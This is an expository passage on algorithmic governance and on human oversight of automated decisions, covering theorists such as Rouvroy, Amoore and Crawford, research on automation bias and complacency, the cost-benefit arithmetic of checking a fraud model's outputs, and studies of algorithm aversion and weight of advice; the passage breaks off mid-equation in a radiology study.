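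### Profiles that people cannot answer

The Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns introduced the term *algorithmic governmentality* for a way of steering people through data. Governmentality is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for the methods by which authorities guide conduct. In a 2013 essay in the journal *Réseaux*, Rouvroy and Berns describe three steps: organisations collect huge quantities of data, software looks for correlations in them, and organisations use the resulting profiles to anticipate what people will do. Their argument can take this form:

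1. A law or an accusation addresses a person, who can obey it, defy it or reply to it.
2. A profile joins fragments of data about a person to patterns found across many others, and nobody asks the person to explain herself.
3. Organisations act on profiles by changing what people see, pay or wait for, often without announcing a decision.
4. People can therefore be governed as bundles of data without ever having an occasion to answer back.

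The argument works well for online prices and rankings. A man who sees a higher fare because of his profile hasn't been accused of anything, and probably doesn't know that other people saw a lower one. The argument works less well for benefits, where the model's referral leads to a caseworker who can ask the claimant questions. The claimant still can't respond to the profile itself because nobody tells her about it, but DWP could change that policy at any time.

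Rouvroy and Berns also think that data mining gives critics less to argue with than older statistics did. Statisticians had to agree on categories such as "unemployed", which other people could dispute. Software that finds its own patterns seems to need no such agreement, although people still decide what to record and what the software should predict.

### From many doubts to one output

The geographer Louise Amoore (2019) argues in *Doubt and the Algorithm* that machine learning turns uncertainties into weights and probabilities rather than eliminating them, and then reduces them to a single number between 0 and 1 that somebody can act on.

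A very small fraud model, invented for illustration, shows how this works. It has three weights: 0.90 for a new bank account, 0.34 for a recent change of address and −1.20 for a confirmed identity document. All three apply to one claimant, so her total is:

0.90 + 0.34 − 1.20 = 0.04

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + *e*^−total), converts the total into a score of 0.51, the model's estimate of the probability that her claim is fraudulent. The office has set the threshold for flagging a claim at 0.5, so hers is flagged.

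If the office retrains the model on slightly different records and the weight for a change of address falls from 0.34 to 0.26, her total becomes −0.04, her score is 0.49, and the answer is no, even though nothing about her has changed. Even if the scores are accurate, about 49 of every 100 people with a score of 0.51 are honest, but a caseworker who sees only the flag cannot tell whether someone scored 0.51 or 0.99.

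The threshold also reflects a judgment about which mistakes are worse. If the scores are accurate and flagging an honest claimant is *h* times as bad as missing a fraudulent one, a threshold of *h* / (*h* + 1) minimizes expected harm.

| Harm of flagging an honest claimant, compared with missing a fraud | Threshold | Score of 0.51 | Score of 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
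| Equally bad | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Four times as bad | 0.8 | No | No |

Statisticians can calculate the threshold once they know *h*, but choosing *h* is what Habermas would call a practical question.

Showing the caseworker 0.51 would help, but it would not show everything that went into the number. A score of 0.51 might come from thousands of similar cases or from almost none. Amoore's manuscript, *Doubtful Algorithms*, describes computer scientists who designed neural networks for border control. One said that he "plays with" his models. He would take a model to the border operations team in the next building, compare its risk scores with the target outputs and adjust it. An officer who receives the finished score sees none of this. Amoore calls the "human in the loop", the person supposed to check the output, "an impossible figure".

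She does not think that opening up the model would solve the problem. Her term *partial account* means an account of a decision that is limited by where it comes from and does not claim to be complete. She argues that people can't fully explain themselves either, so it is wrong to demand a complete explanation. She would rather show the doubts and limits at each point in the process. For example, a face-matching system might come with a statement that it fails in 14% of cases (her hypothetical figure) because of the lighting.

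Her main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the company that made the seals had warned against launching in the cold. NASA pointed to 24 earlier flights without losing a shuttle, and put the probability of failure at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, asked engineers to write their own estimates on slips of paper. The seal engineers wrote 1 in 25, and the estimate for the main engines was 1 in 200.

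NASA's record of successful flights was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each flight had an independent 1 in 25 chance of failure, the probability of 24 successes in a row would still be about 38%. Amoore says that Feynman wanted to dramatise how incalculable the risk was, not to correct a wrong number. But his slips of paper also had numbers on them, and those numbers made NASA's figure look absurd. The episode seems to support better calculation at least as much as it supports doubts that calculation cannot express.

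### Keeping rival outputs in view

If a single output hides disagreement, one remedy is to show several. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that every consensus excludes somebody, so a democracy needs *agonism*, which is open and lasting conflict between opponents who have real alternatives to choose from. In *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, Crawford (2016) applies this idea to platforms that rank and remove content. She suggests that sites such as YouTube and Facebook could copy Wikipedia, which lets readers see earlier versions of a page and the arguments behind the changes. There would then be a public record of why people objected to a removed video and who defended it.

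Crawford prefers this to publishing the algorithm, partly because companies would refuse and few people would understand the result. But one of her own examples shows that visible disagreement may achieve little. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users searched photographs for suspects, and hundreds voted for a theory that one suspect was a missing student. Other users objected in the same discussion, but the theory still rose to the top, and news organisations named the student, who had nothing to do with the attack.

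In a 2019 article on privacy and the "incomputable self", the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt proposed *agonistic machine learning*. She argues that software can model a person in many ways, none of which captures the whole person. Companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning should therefore have to explore other ways of turning the same person or event into data, and make those alternatives available. A caseworker in the benefits office might then see that one model gave the claimant 0.51 and another 0.49, and ask what made the difference.

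Even with rival models, the office would still have to pay the claimant or refuse. Somebody would also have to choose the models, and two models trained on the same biased refusals could agree because they share that bias. Hildebrandt's proposal is most useful when the models differ in something people can argue about, such as which records to use or what counts as fraud.

### Whether algorithms have this much power

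The sociologist Malte Ziewitz would be wary of much of this. In *Governing Algorithms* (2016), his introduction to the journal issue that included Crawford's article, he describes an "algorithmic drama" in two acts. Writers first present algorithms as powerful actors that rule more and more of life. Then they explain that nobody can see how algorithms work, which makes them seem even more powerful. Writers can end up repeating this drama instead of finding out what a particular system does.

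Amoore writes that every output of a machine learning algorithm, even one that leads to a wrongful detention, goes back into adjusting a later model. In practice, this happens only if somebody notices the mistake, records it and decides to retrain. Crawford is more careful, and warns against "fetishizing the algorithm" while ignoring the people around it.

*Algorithms in Practice* (2017), by the sociologist Angèle Christin, compares newsrooms, where software tracks how many people read each article, with criminal courts that use risk scores. In both, Christin found a gap between what the tools were supposed to do and what they did. Journalists and legal professionals dragged their feet, manipulated the tools or criticised them openly. Some judges and prosecutors paid little attention to the risk scores in their files.

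Her findings count against the claim that outputs simply take over professional judgment. They do not show how common this resistance is, because such fieldwork studies a few places closely. Judges and reporters also have more status and independence than a caseworker whose manager counts overrides. Quiet resistance does not necessarily help the affected person either, since a judge who ignores a score may rely on a hunch instead. In a later study of police and courts, Christin and the sociologist Sarah Brayne found that predictive tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation.

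Researchers could test several of the theorists' claims more directly. If Marcuse is right, people who can complain only by ticking boxes should become more likely to think their problem is theirs alone. A complaints office could give some people a form with boxes and others a blank page, and later ask both groups what they thought had gone wrong. Habermas's argument suggests that a council will debate its goals less after it adopts a scoring system, and researchers might be able to check this in the council's minutes. To test Rouvroy and Berns's claim, an agency could choose some people at random, tell them about their profiles, and see whether they replied and whether the replies changed anything.

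Other claims are interpretations, which people have to judge by how well they make sense of many cases. No experiment could show that Western reason as a whole tends towards domination, especially if resistance counts as evidence for it. Amoore's view that nobody can give a complete account of themselves is also philosophical. Weizenbaum's central claim is moral. If an experiment found that a computer sentenced people more consistently than judges did, he could accept the result and still object to letting a computer send anyone to prison.

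## Why people who monitor automation stop checking it

Human factors researchers have found that people who monitor a system that is nearly always right look less closely over time, because they have little reason to. This can happen even to conscientious people who are free to object. It is a more ordinary reason than the ones critical theorists give, who look to society at large to explain why people stop objecting.

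### The monitor's job

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because they consider human operators slow and unreliable, then leave the operators with whatever they couldn't automate, including watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

Experiments going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

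Operators may also not know enough to check the computer. A company installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator did. If the computer also works faster and takes more variables into account, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But the company automated those decisions because it thought the operator's judgment wasn't good enough, which is why Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

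Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe starts to leak, for example, a controller may run the pump harder to keep the pressure steady. The operator sees a normal reading until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Some of this applies poorly to office work, because caseworkers don't watch a dial continuously or have to respond to a flag immediately. But they are no better able than plant operators to redo the computer's calculation.

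Bainbridge also knew of operators who trusted automation too little. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

### What the early experiments found

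Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how people monitor automation, using a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed.

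For some participants, the automated routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching its failures.

Some people in the constant group had an automated routine that performed poorly throughout, so high reliability alone does not explain the result. Perhaps people form an early impression of a system and stop revising that impression if nothing seems to change.

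Participants whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them when they had other tasks to do. A caseworker with a ringing phone and a long queue is more like the participants who also had to fly the plane.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers using a basic flight simulator, and half of them had the aid. The aid, which was very reliable but not perfect, monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do.

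When the aid failed, people could make both omission and commission errors. People without the aid did better overall. Aviation Today reports that people with the aid had far lower response rates than volunteers who relied on their instruments alone.

The comparison group matters because people also miss things without computers. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports on the same kind of experiment, in which people faced the same events with and without an aid. It concludes that the aid, rather than general carelessness, caused the extra omission errors. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly.

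Such an aid could therefore be good or bad overall. Suppose it raises the chance of a correct response by 2 percentage points on 98 ordinary events and lowers it by 40 points on two failures. On average, people would handle about two more ordinary events correctly and 0.8 fewer failures correctly, a small net gain in correct responses. But if mishandling a failure does ten times as much damage as mishandling an ordinary event, the aid does more harm than good.

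### Whether experience, training or responsibility helps

Students in a simulator have little at stake, so researchers also tested professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave airline-style scenarios to pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible.

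In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directions (commission errors). Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because a wrong recommendation gives a trained person something to be suspicious of, whereas when the system reports nothing, people have to remember to check without a prompt.

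*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that both experts and beginners are prone to automation bias, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The conclusion about training and instructions seems too pessimistic for commission errors, at least if reducing them counts as success.

The evidence on experience is mixed. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 finding that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Experience teaches people what usually goes wrong, but it also gives them more hours of seeing the automation work, which may make them check it less.

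### How good performance hides failures

Parasuraman and Manzey put attention at the centre of both complacency and automation bias. Their model includes a loop, which works roughly like this:

1. A system performs well, so the operator comes to expect that it will.
2. She has other work, and moves her attention to tasks that seem to need it more.
3. She checks fewer of the system's outputs, and therefore finds fewer of its errors.
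4. Finding few errors makes the system seem even more reliable, so she checks less again.

The loop can continue until a failure is too obvious to miss. It doesn't require laziness, or even a decision to trust the system.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and an operator who checks an output has a 70% chance of spotting an error. She will find about 14 errors and miss six if she checks every output, but find only about three and miss 17 if she checks one in five. If she judges the system by how many errors she finds, she will think it has become about five times better when she starts checking less.

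She can avoid this mistake by dividing the errors she finds by the outputs she checked. Fourteen in 1,000 and 2.8 in 200 are both 1.4%. But few people keep such a count in their heads, and small samples are unreliable anyway. If 1.4% of outputs are wrong and she checks 50 chosen at random, she has a 49% chance of finding no errors. If the error rate doubles to 2.8%, she still has a 24% chance of finding none.

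A caseworker may not learn of her mistakes from other feedback. If she refuses an honest claimant who then gives up, the office hears nothing more. If she approves a fraudulent claim and nobody catches it, it looks like an honest one.

### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything, so some checks must not be worth making. A check changes nothing if the output is right, or if the output is wrong and the check misses the error. It helps only when the output is wrong and the check catches it. A check therefore pays, on average, when

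*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Here *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *c* is the probability that a check catches the error, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *k* is the time and effort the check takes.

Imagine a benefits office whose system is wrong in 2% of cases. A check catches 70% of errors, each error caught saves £500, and a check takes £10 of staff time. The expected gain is

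0.02 × 0.70 × £500 = £7

Each check costs the office £10 and saves it £7 on average, for a net loss of £3. Checking would save money overall if the error rate rose above about 2.9%, the loss from an uncaught error rose above about £714, or a check cost less than £7. Better checking alone could at most break even, because a check that caught every error would save an average of £10.

The formula overstates the gain from checking in one way, because it doesn't count the correct outputs that checkers sometimes overturn. If the caseworker overturns 1% of correct outputs and each mistake costs £500, the average loss is £4.90 per check, which reduces the gain from £7 to £2.10.

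But an average error rate can hide groups for whom checking is clearly worthwhile. If the system is wrong for 8% of claimants over 55, the expected gain from checking each of their cases is £28. The office can save money by checking those cases and few of the others, but it will discover the pattern only if somebody checks some cases from every group.

#### When someone else bears the loss

So far the office has counted the whole loss. Suppose instead that a wrongful refusal costs the office £500 for an appeal and the claimant £1,500 in debt and unpaid rent, for a total of £2,000.

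| Whose losses count | Loss per error | Expected gain from a check | Worth £10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office only | £500 | £7 | No |
| Claimant only | £1,500 | £21 | Yes |
| Both | £2,000 | £28 | Yes |

The check is now well worth making, but an office that considers only its own budget won't make it. The office would have to bear about £714 of the damage, or 36%, to break even on checking. The claimant would pay £10 for a check if she had the money, but she usually can't order one.

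The caseworker may have even less reason to check than the office, because he bears none of the £2,000 and the check takes time he needs for his other cases. Skipping it could therefore be sensible for him, even if it leaves claimants with losses that a £10 check could have prevented.

### Pathologists who gave up correct answers

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task pathologists do routinely. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with help from an AI system. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit per image.

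The AI was a working model with realistic faults. It was very accurate on about half the images and made errors of various sizes on the rest.

The researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells, the threshold a sample needs for a common kind of DNA test, as the true figure. They counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the expert's second estimate was wrong too.

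In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who was initially on the correct side of the threshold crossed it to agree with the AI, which was wrong. Agreeing with the AI corrected an expert's initial error in another 29 cases, so these changes did slightly more harm than good.

But the AI made their estimates more accurate on average. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. Both results can be true because a small improvement to an estimate far from the 25% threshold reduces the average error without moving the estimate across the threshold.

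Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, as it occurred in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points) than without it (19.4 points), but errors varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 20.7 and 17.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is stronger that people relied on the AI more under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Experts with more years in the field relied on it less, but the researchers point out that this could also lead them to ignore good advice.

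The 7% figure probably includes some changes that the AI did not cause. An expert who says 24% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later without any advice. A group that made both estimates unaided would have shown how often this happens, but the experiment didn't have one.

### West Point cadets and the public

In war, trusting automation too much or too little can be deadly. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes how the American Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War, killing three people. Investigators suspected excessive trust in the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although, according to the paper, the ship's computer system had correctly identified it as civilian.

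Kahn and her co-authors compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as well tested or still in testing.

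The researchers counted automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI, using only the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed. Cadets made this switch in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

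Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the source of advice was described as well tested, which is sensible. The young members of the public responded about equally to both descriptions.

Kahn and her co-authors suggest that military education helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52%. The analysis adjusted for practice scores but could not remove the effect of the three years between the surveys.

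The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and calls this algorithm aversion. That figure may be misleading, because it seems to include trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice in those rounds, close to the reported total of 516. If the total does include trials where the AI agreed, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

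### Why the rates cannot be compared

The two experiments counted different things, so the 7% figure for pathologists does not show that they are more prone to automation bias than cadets and less prone than the public.

| | Pathology experiment | West Point experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate a percentage | Choose friend or enemy |
| Time between answers | Two weeks | Moments |
| What counts as automation bias | Crossing from the correct side of 25% when the AI is also wrong | Switching to the AI's wrong answer |
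| Main rate is a share of | All estimates made with AI | All easier trials with AI advice |
| How often the AI was wrong | Depended on a real model | About half the time, by design |

The last two rows matter most. Suppose people accept wrong advice 18% of the time. They will make this mistake in 9% of all trials if half of the advice is wrong, but in only 0.36% if 2% of it is wrong, even though they are just as likely to accept wrong advice when they get it. To compare groups fairly, researchers would need to divide by the number of cases where someone was right at first and the AI was wrong, as the measure of relative self-reliance does.

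In both experiments, people also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. So the experiments measured whether people gave up a judgment they had already made, and could not detect omission errors. A caseworker who sees the flag first may never form an independent judgment, so these rates may not apply well to him.

### When correcting an error takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, 2025) reports a larger experiment that is more directly relevant to the effort of checking. In it, 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labeling task. The researchers randomly varied how good the first three suggestions were, whether participants had to correct the errors they reported, and whether they could earn extra money for good performance.

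Having to make corrections led people to engage less and accept more wrong suggestions. The formula would predict this, since reporting an error now meant extra work. Staff who use COMPAS face a similar imbalance, because they must give a reason only when they override a score.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate, while people who favoured automation accepted too much of the AI's output. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, however, so making someone more sceptical would not necessarily make them more accurate. In a task with fewer errors, sceptics might waste more time.

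### Whether complacency is a mistake

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a failure doesn't prove an operator was complacent. Attention is limited, so it makes sense to give more of it to unreliable equipment. Even an ideal operator would sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable system failed. On this view, researchers can call someone complacent only after working out how often that person should have checked the system.

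This is a good objection to much of the evidence. The flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues showed that people missed failures when they had other tasks, but not that they would have done better overall by neglecting those tasks. When the loss is £500, a caseworker in the benefits office who never checks would miss every error but still save his employer money.

A sensible decision to save effort does not fully explain why people stop checking automation. In experiments by Skitka and colleagues, people followed the computer even when the instruments in front of them contradicted it and looking at those instruments took very little effort. The pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. They seem to have believed that they had seen confirmation, whereas someone who sensibly decides not to look should know that they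 didn't look.

Better evidence would come from recording the checks as well as the errors. Researchers could track people's eyes or log which documents they open, then compare how much they check with how much would be best given the error rate, the stakes and their other work. People who allocate their attention sensibly should check more when errors become more likely or more harmful, and less when checking costs more. If a caseworker learns that the error rate has risen from 2% to 10% and still checks as rarely as before, even though a £10 check would now gain £35, it is fair to call the caseworker complacent.

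An office could run part of this test by telling caseworkers about a real change in the system's error rate and seeing whether they open more files. Planting false outputs to keep them alert would be riskier. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if managers artificially increase its failures, and they may then reject correct outputs.

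## How much weight people give to a machine's advice

Someone who does look closely at an output still has to decide how far to trust it over their own view. When the output is a number, researchers can measure this. They ask a person for an estimate, show them the advice, let them revise the estimate, and calculate the *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

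Suppose a housing officer expects a repair to take 40 days, a program predicts 80, and she changes her estimate to 60. She has moved 20 days out of a possible 40, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept to 40 days and 1 if she had switched to 80.

The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, an officer who goes from 79 days to 82 after advice of 80 scores 3. Researchers often limit extreme scores by counting anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. Averages can also be ambiguous, because a group with an average of 0.5 might all have moved halfway to the advice, or half of them might have ignored it while the other half adopted it.

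### How much weight the advice deserves

A weight of 0.5 doesn't show whether the officer trusted the program too much or too little, because that depends on how accurate each of them is. There is a simple benchmark if neither tends to guess too high or too low, and if their errors are independent, so that knowing one error tells you nothing about the other. For a weight *w*, the average squared error of the final estimate is

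(1 − *w*)² × person's error variance + *w*² × machine's error variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely errors spread. The average squared error is smallest when

*w* = person's error variance / (person's error variance + machine's error variance)

If the officer's errors have a standard deviation of 10 days and the program's have a standard deviation of 5, the variances are 100 and 25, and the best weight for the program's estimate is 100/125, or 0.8.

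| Weight on the program | Spread of final errors (days) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5.0 |

By giving the program a weight of 0.5, the officer questions it too much. She would do better to copy it, and better still to give it a weight of 0.8. But if the program's errors had a spread of 20 days, the best weight would be 0.2, and she would be trusting it too much at 0.5.

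The best weight depends heavily on whether her errors are independent of the program's. If the two had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the program's estimate in the original example would be 1, because her own estimate would add nothing. Calculating the benchmark also requires knowing both error spreads, and few offices keep records of how accurate their staff would have been without the computer.

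### Preferring the algorithm and still using it too little

People often give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for people who thought it was the average guess of earlier participants.

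The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 for the algorithm's advice and 0.21 for human advice) and how much one stranger would like another as a date (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and her co-authors also asked 119 academics, many of them specialists in decision making, to guess the result of the dating experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

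People's willingness to rely on an algorithm depends on whose judgment is the alternative. In another experiment, 403 people chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore confidence in one's own judgment, and an employee who rejects a computer's advice might reject a colleague's even more readily.

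People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it far too little weight. In an experiment with another 671 people, Logg and her co-authors told some that their advice came from one randomly chosen earlier participant, and the rest that it came from an algorithm based on 314 participants' estimates. One random person is about as accurate as another, so advice from one person deserves a weight of 0.5. An average of 314 independent estimates has 1/314 of the variance of a single estimate, so the formula gives the algorithm's advice a weight of 314/315, or almost 1.

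| Source of advice | Best weight | Actual weight | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier participant | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Algorithm using 314 participants | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

People gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the person's, but they underweighted the algorithm's advice by much more. Their caution was more reasonable than this suggests. They were told that the algorithm was "based on" 314 people but not how it combined those people's estimates, so they couldn't be sure that it used the estimates well.

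### What changes after people see errors

None of those participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with nearly 2,400 people in total, of what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They predicted how well real students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience, and they could use a statistical model built on the same kind of data.

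The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten paid rounds. Each forecast within five percentiles of the student's true rank earned a dollar.

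The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. But people who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had watched it outperform them. Dietvorst and his colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

In this work, the groups that had not seen any forecasts either preferred the model or were about evenly divided. Logg and her co-authors point out that the work doesn't show that people generally dislike algorithms, though other writers have often cited it for that claim.

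Some loss of confidence is reasonable after seeing errors, especially for anyone who expected the model to be nearly perfect. People who saw only the model's errors also had no record of their own to compare them with. The behaviour of people who saw both is harder to defend, but even a clearly better forecaster is quite often less accurate on a particular forecast. If both sets of errors were bell-shaped, with a spread of 10 for the person and 5 for the machine, the person would be closer in about 30% of cases, or four or five times in 15 forecasts. Someone who remembers those cases could easily think they were nearly as accurate as the machine.

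People seem to accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they have some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people would use one if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

These studies also help explain how people in the same workplace could trust one system too little and another too much. Participants in the practice stage learned how accurate each forecast was as soon as it was made. Operators who rarely check a system, or who never learn how a case turned out, don't get that feedback. They could then lose trust in a fairly good system whose mistakes are obvious while still trusting a worse one whose mistakes are hidden.

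### Whether the task seems suited to a machine

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), their summary of six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, reports that 2.1% of people clicked on an advertisement for dating advice when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%.

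Differences between the studies may explain why the dating result seems to contradict Logg and her co-authors, whose participants gave algorithms more weight even about romance. Those participants were predicting how one stranger would rate another on a scale from 1 to 100, and the human alternative was a crowd of 48 people. Someone who clicks on a dating advertisement may want help with their own life. A click also measures interest in a service, and a person could be interested in advice without giving it much weight.

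Castelo and his co-authors changed how objective a task seemed without changing the task itself. They asked people to rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Average reliance was 0.22 on their scale when they described stock prices as driven by feelings and intuition, and 0.41 when they described prices as depending on numerical indicators. Telling people that algorithms can make art and understand emotions raised reliance to 0.36 under the first description and barely changed it under the second.

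Castelo and his co-authors recommend that marketers use such descriptions to increase the use of algorithms and improve decisions. But decisions will improve only if people were giving the algorithm too little weight. A company with a poor algorithm could use the same descriptions, and its customers would be worse off. The same caution applies to the large body of research on reducing people's aversion to algorithms. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to do this.

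### Where the debate stands

Larger reviews have since shifted the debate from whether people are averse to algorithms in general to when they are. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others), found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task requires attention to the individual. Otherwise, they prefer humans by about half a standard deviation on average.

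This would explain why people might accept an algorithm's route to the hospital but not its choice of treatment. It also suggests that a benefits claimant with unusual circumstances would object to a fraud score even if she believed it was accurate on average, because she would want someone to consider her own case.

The meta-analysis also found a stronger preference for AI in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, the reverse of the pattern in the experiment on moral advice.

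The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, which separated bystanders who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It found a strong preference for human advice among those who must decide. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Logg and her co-authors, whose participants also had to act on the advice. The difference may be because consumers often want advice about their own lives, while the participants in those experiments were estimating facts about other people and things.

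People also respond, as they should, to evidence that advice is good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Of the characteristics examined, only information suggesting that the advice was good independently predicted how much weight people gave it. In the photograph experiment, the word "algorithm" may have served as such information. If so, people were responding to a general reputation that a particular algorithm may or may not deserve.

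### Why good advice didn't help radiologists

Professionals can give some weight to an accurate system's advice and still gain nothing from it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's probability that each condition was present, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as doctors' notes and laboratory results, which the AI did not use. The researchers judged the radiologists' answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

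The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their own probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. Seeing the predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI did not have.

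Open distrust doesn't explain this, because only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

To find the cause, Agarwal and his co-authors compared how the same radiologist read the same X-ray with and without the AI. They worked in odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal reader would start with her own odds and multiply them by the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more common such a prediction is among patients who have the condition than among those who don't. The equation that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour was, apart from a constant,

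log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of AI's evidence) + 0.87 × log(own odds)

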